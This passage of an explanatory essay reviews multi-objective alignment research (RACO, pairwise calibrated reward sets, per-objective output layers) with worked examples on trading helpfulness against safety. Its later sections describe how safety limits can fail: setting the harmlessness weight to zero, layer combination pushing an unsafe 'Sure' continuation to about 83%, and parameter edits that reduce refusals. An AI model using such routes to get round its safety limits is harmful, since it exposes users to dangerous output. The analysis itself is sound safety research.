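3. Find the mix of directions that best protects whichever objective would otherwise gain least.
4. Cap each objective's share of that mix at its own priority weight.
5. Add a correction in the direction of the capped mix to the weighted sum, then change the parameters accordingly.

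Suppose a model has only two parameters. Helpfulness improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so the two partly conflict. The developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The correction is 0.8 times as long as the weighted sum, a setting that Chen and colleagues used for some models. The gains for a small step are then proportional to these numbers:

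| Direction of the step | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum alone | +0.52 | −0.12 |
| With the correction, no cap | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| With the capped correction | +0.53 | +0.24 |

The weighted sum makes the model less safe, even though another step would improve both objectives. The uncapped correction finds such a step but treats the objectives as equally important, regardless of the developer's priorities. The cap reduces safety's share of the mix from 0.81 to 0.30, which still improves both objectives while favouring helpfulness.

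If the directions that improve each of the two objectives were exactly opposite, no small step could improve both. Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, RACO approaches points where no small step improves every objective at once. Another dataset or training method might still produce a better model.

RACO was tested on helpfulness and harmlessness with 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons with two other methods, with win rates of 53% to 77%. With equal weights, it won five of eight. The percentages are consistent with about 166 judgments per comparison, so a win rate of 54% could easily be chance. When harmlessness had the larger weight, RACO's models were somewhat less harmless than the alternatives but much more helpful.

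A test on summaries shows why such gains have limits. Chen and colleagues trained models for quality and brevity on about 93,000 pairs of summaries, and in 60% of the pairs the better summary was the longer one. RACO improved the scores for both aims, while the other methods generally improved the score with more weight and worsened the other. Each score measures how strongly the model favours the summary that is preferable for that aim. When the better summary is the longer one, the two scores for that pair always add up to one, whatever the training method, so any increase in the combined score must come from the remaining pairs. Something similar probably holds for safety and creative use, which may still conflict on requests like the one with the reclaimed slur while the rest of a model's behaviour improves on both.

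Chen and colleagues didn't measure variety. A developer could add it as an objective, using pairs of good stories with the rarer one labeled as preferred, and test whether RACO improves variety and harmlessness together.

### Several reward functions instead of one

People who judge the same quality also disagree, and a single reward function tends to favour the majority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a small set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the share of reward functions that score one of them higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If *p* is the share of raters and *p̂* is the share of reward functions, the error is the average of (*p̂* − *p*)² over pairs of answers.

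If 60% of raters prefer a hopeful ending, a single reward function that ranks hopeful endings higher has an error of 0.4², or 0.16. Five equally weighted functions, three of which rank hopeful endings higher, have an error of zero. The developer would train one language model on each function and pick a model at random for each request. Even if strong optimisation made every model write only the ending its function ranks higher, about 60% of the stories would end hopefully, compared with 98% in the earlier example with one reward function and β = 0.1.

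The method needs the actual split of votes, so it uses every rater's judgment, as the best training sets in Ali and colleagues' study did. It doesn't need data on which group each rater belongs to. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to one over the acceptable error. On four datasets, sets of two to four learned functions already had a lower error than any single fixed ranking could, and the gains levelled off at about six functions.

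Halpern and colleagues had the reward functions rank 100 candidate answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed. They didn't train a language model on each function, so these results don't show how varied the final output would be. It could still have little variety, since five models that each tell only one story would produce at most five stories.

Halpern and colleagues didn't measure safety either, but they do consider reward functions that represent extreme views. They prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with the population at least twice as much as the best possible function does, without losing much calibration. This offers little protection where people are divided. In one of their datasets, an average of 63% of raters sided with the majority, so even the best function disagrees with at least 37% of judgments, and a function would have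 to disagree with at least 74% to be removed. No function could reach that threshold, because even one that always matched the minority would disagree with only 63%. The test also averages over all kinds of prompts, so a function that scored stories as most people would but favoured answers with drug recipes would hardly stand out.

### Adjustable values and fixed limits

One objection to methods that let users or developers choose between values is that people will choose less safety. Tsoi and Dönmez acknowledge that the weight that balances helpfulness and harmlessness can also produce less safe output. In their experiment, the harm score rose from −2.37 to 13.20 as the weight moved from one end of its range to the other. Chen and colleagues released only the trained models they had found to be safe. The weights may also be adjustable after training. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment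 Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give one model a separate output layer for each objective, so someone who controlled the weights could change them with every request and could set the weight on harmlessness to zero.

A model could keep some limits fixed and let users vary everything else. A novelist could choose bleak or hopeful endings, and a traveller could ask for a detailed plan or an open itinerary, but neither could use these settings to get a drug recipe. Protection from abuse could also be fixed for every group. Brito and colleagues found that targeted training can extend this protection to groups that the safety data never mention. Halpern and colleagues accept limits of this kind, noting that on highly contested or sensitive issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the split of opinion in the population, though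 too many refusals make a model less useful.

If a developer has several models, each of which gives unsafe answers to a given request at most 1% of the time, then picking one of them at random also gives unsafe answers at most 1% of the time. This holds whatever the probability of picking each model, so users can set those probabilities themselves without exceeding the 1% limit. Users of Halpern and colleagues' set of models could therefore choose freely among viewpoints if every model in it had passed the same safety test.

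The guarantee doesn't cover designs that combine models before choosing each word. Shen and colleagues add up the weighted scores from their output layers, which amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose two layers each refuse 99% of the time, but one starts its refusals with "Sorry" and the other with "I". Each gives the other's usual first word a probability of one in a million, and gives "Sure", which leads to the recipe, a probability of 1%. Combining the layers with equal weights raises "Sure" to about 83%, because it is the only word to which both layers give more than a negligible probability. Real layers in one model would differ much less, but the example shows why a developer has to test the combined settings as well as each objective by itself.

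If some limits are fixed, someone still has to decide which ones. Few users would object to a ban on drug recipes, but a ban on slurs would affect the gay writer's dialogue, and a rule that villains must be unpersuasive would affect a great deal of fiction. Tsoi and Dönmez leave it to the people affected by the trade-offs to choose which ones to expose. Whether or not a model has adjustable values, someone who has its parameters and can edit them can change any limit, as Yoon and colleagues did to reduce refusals.
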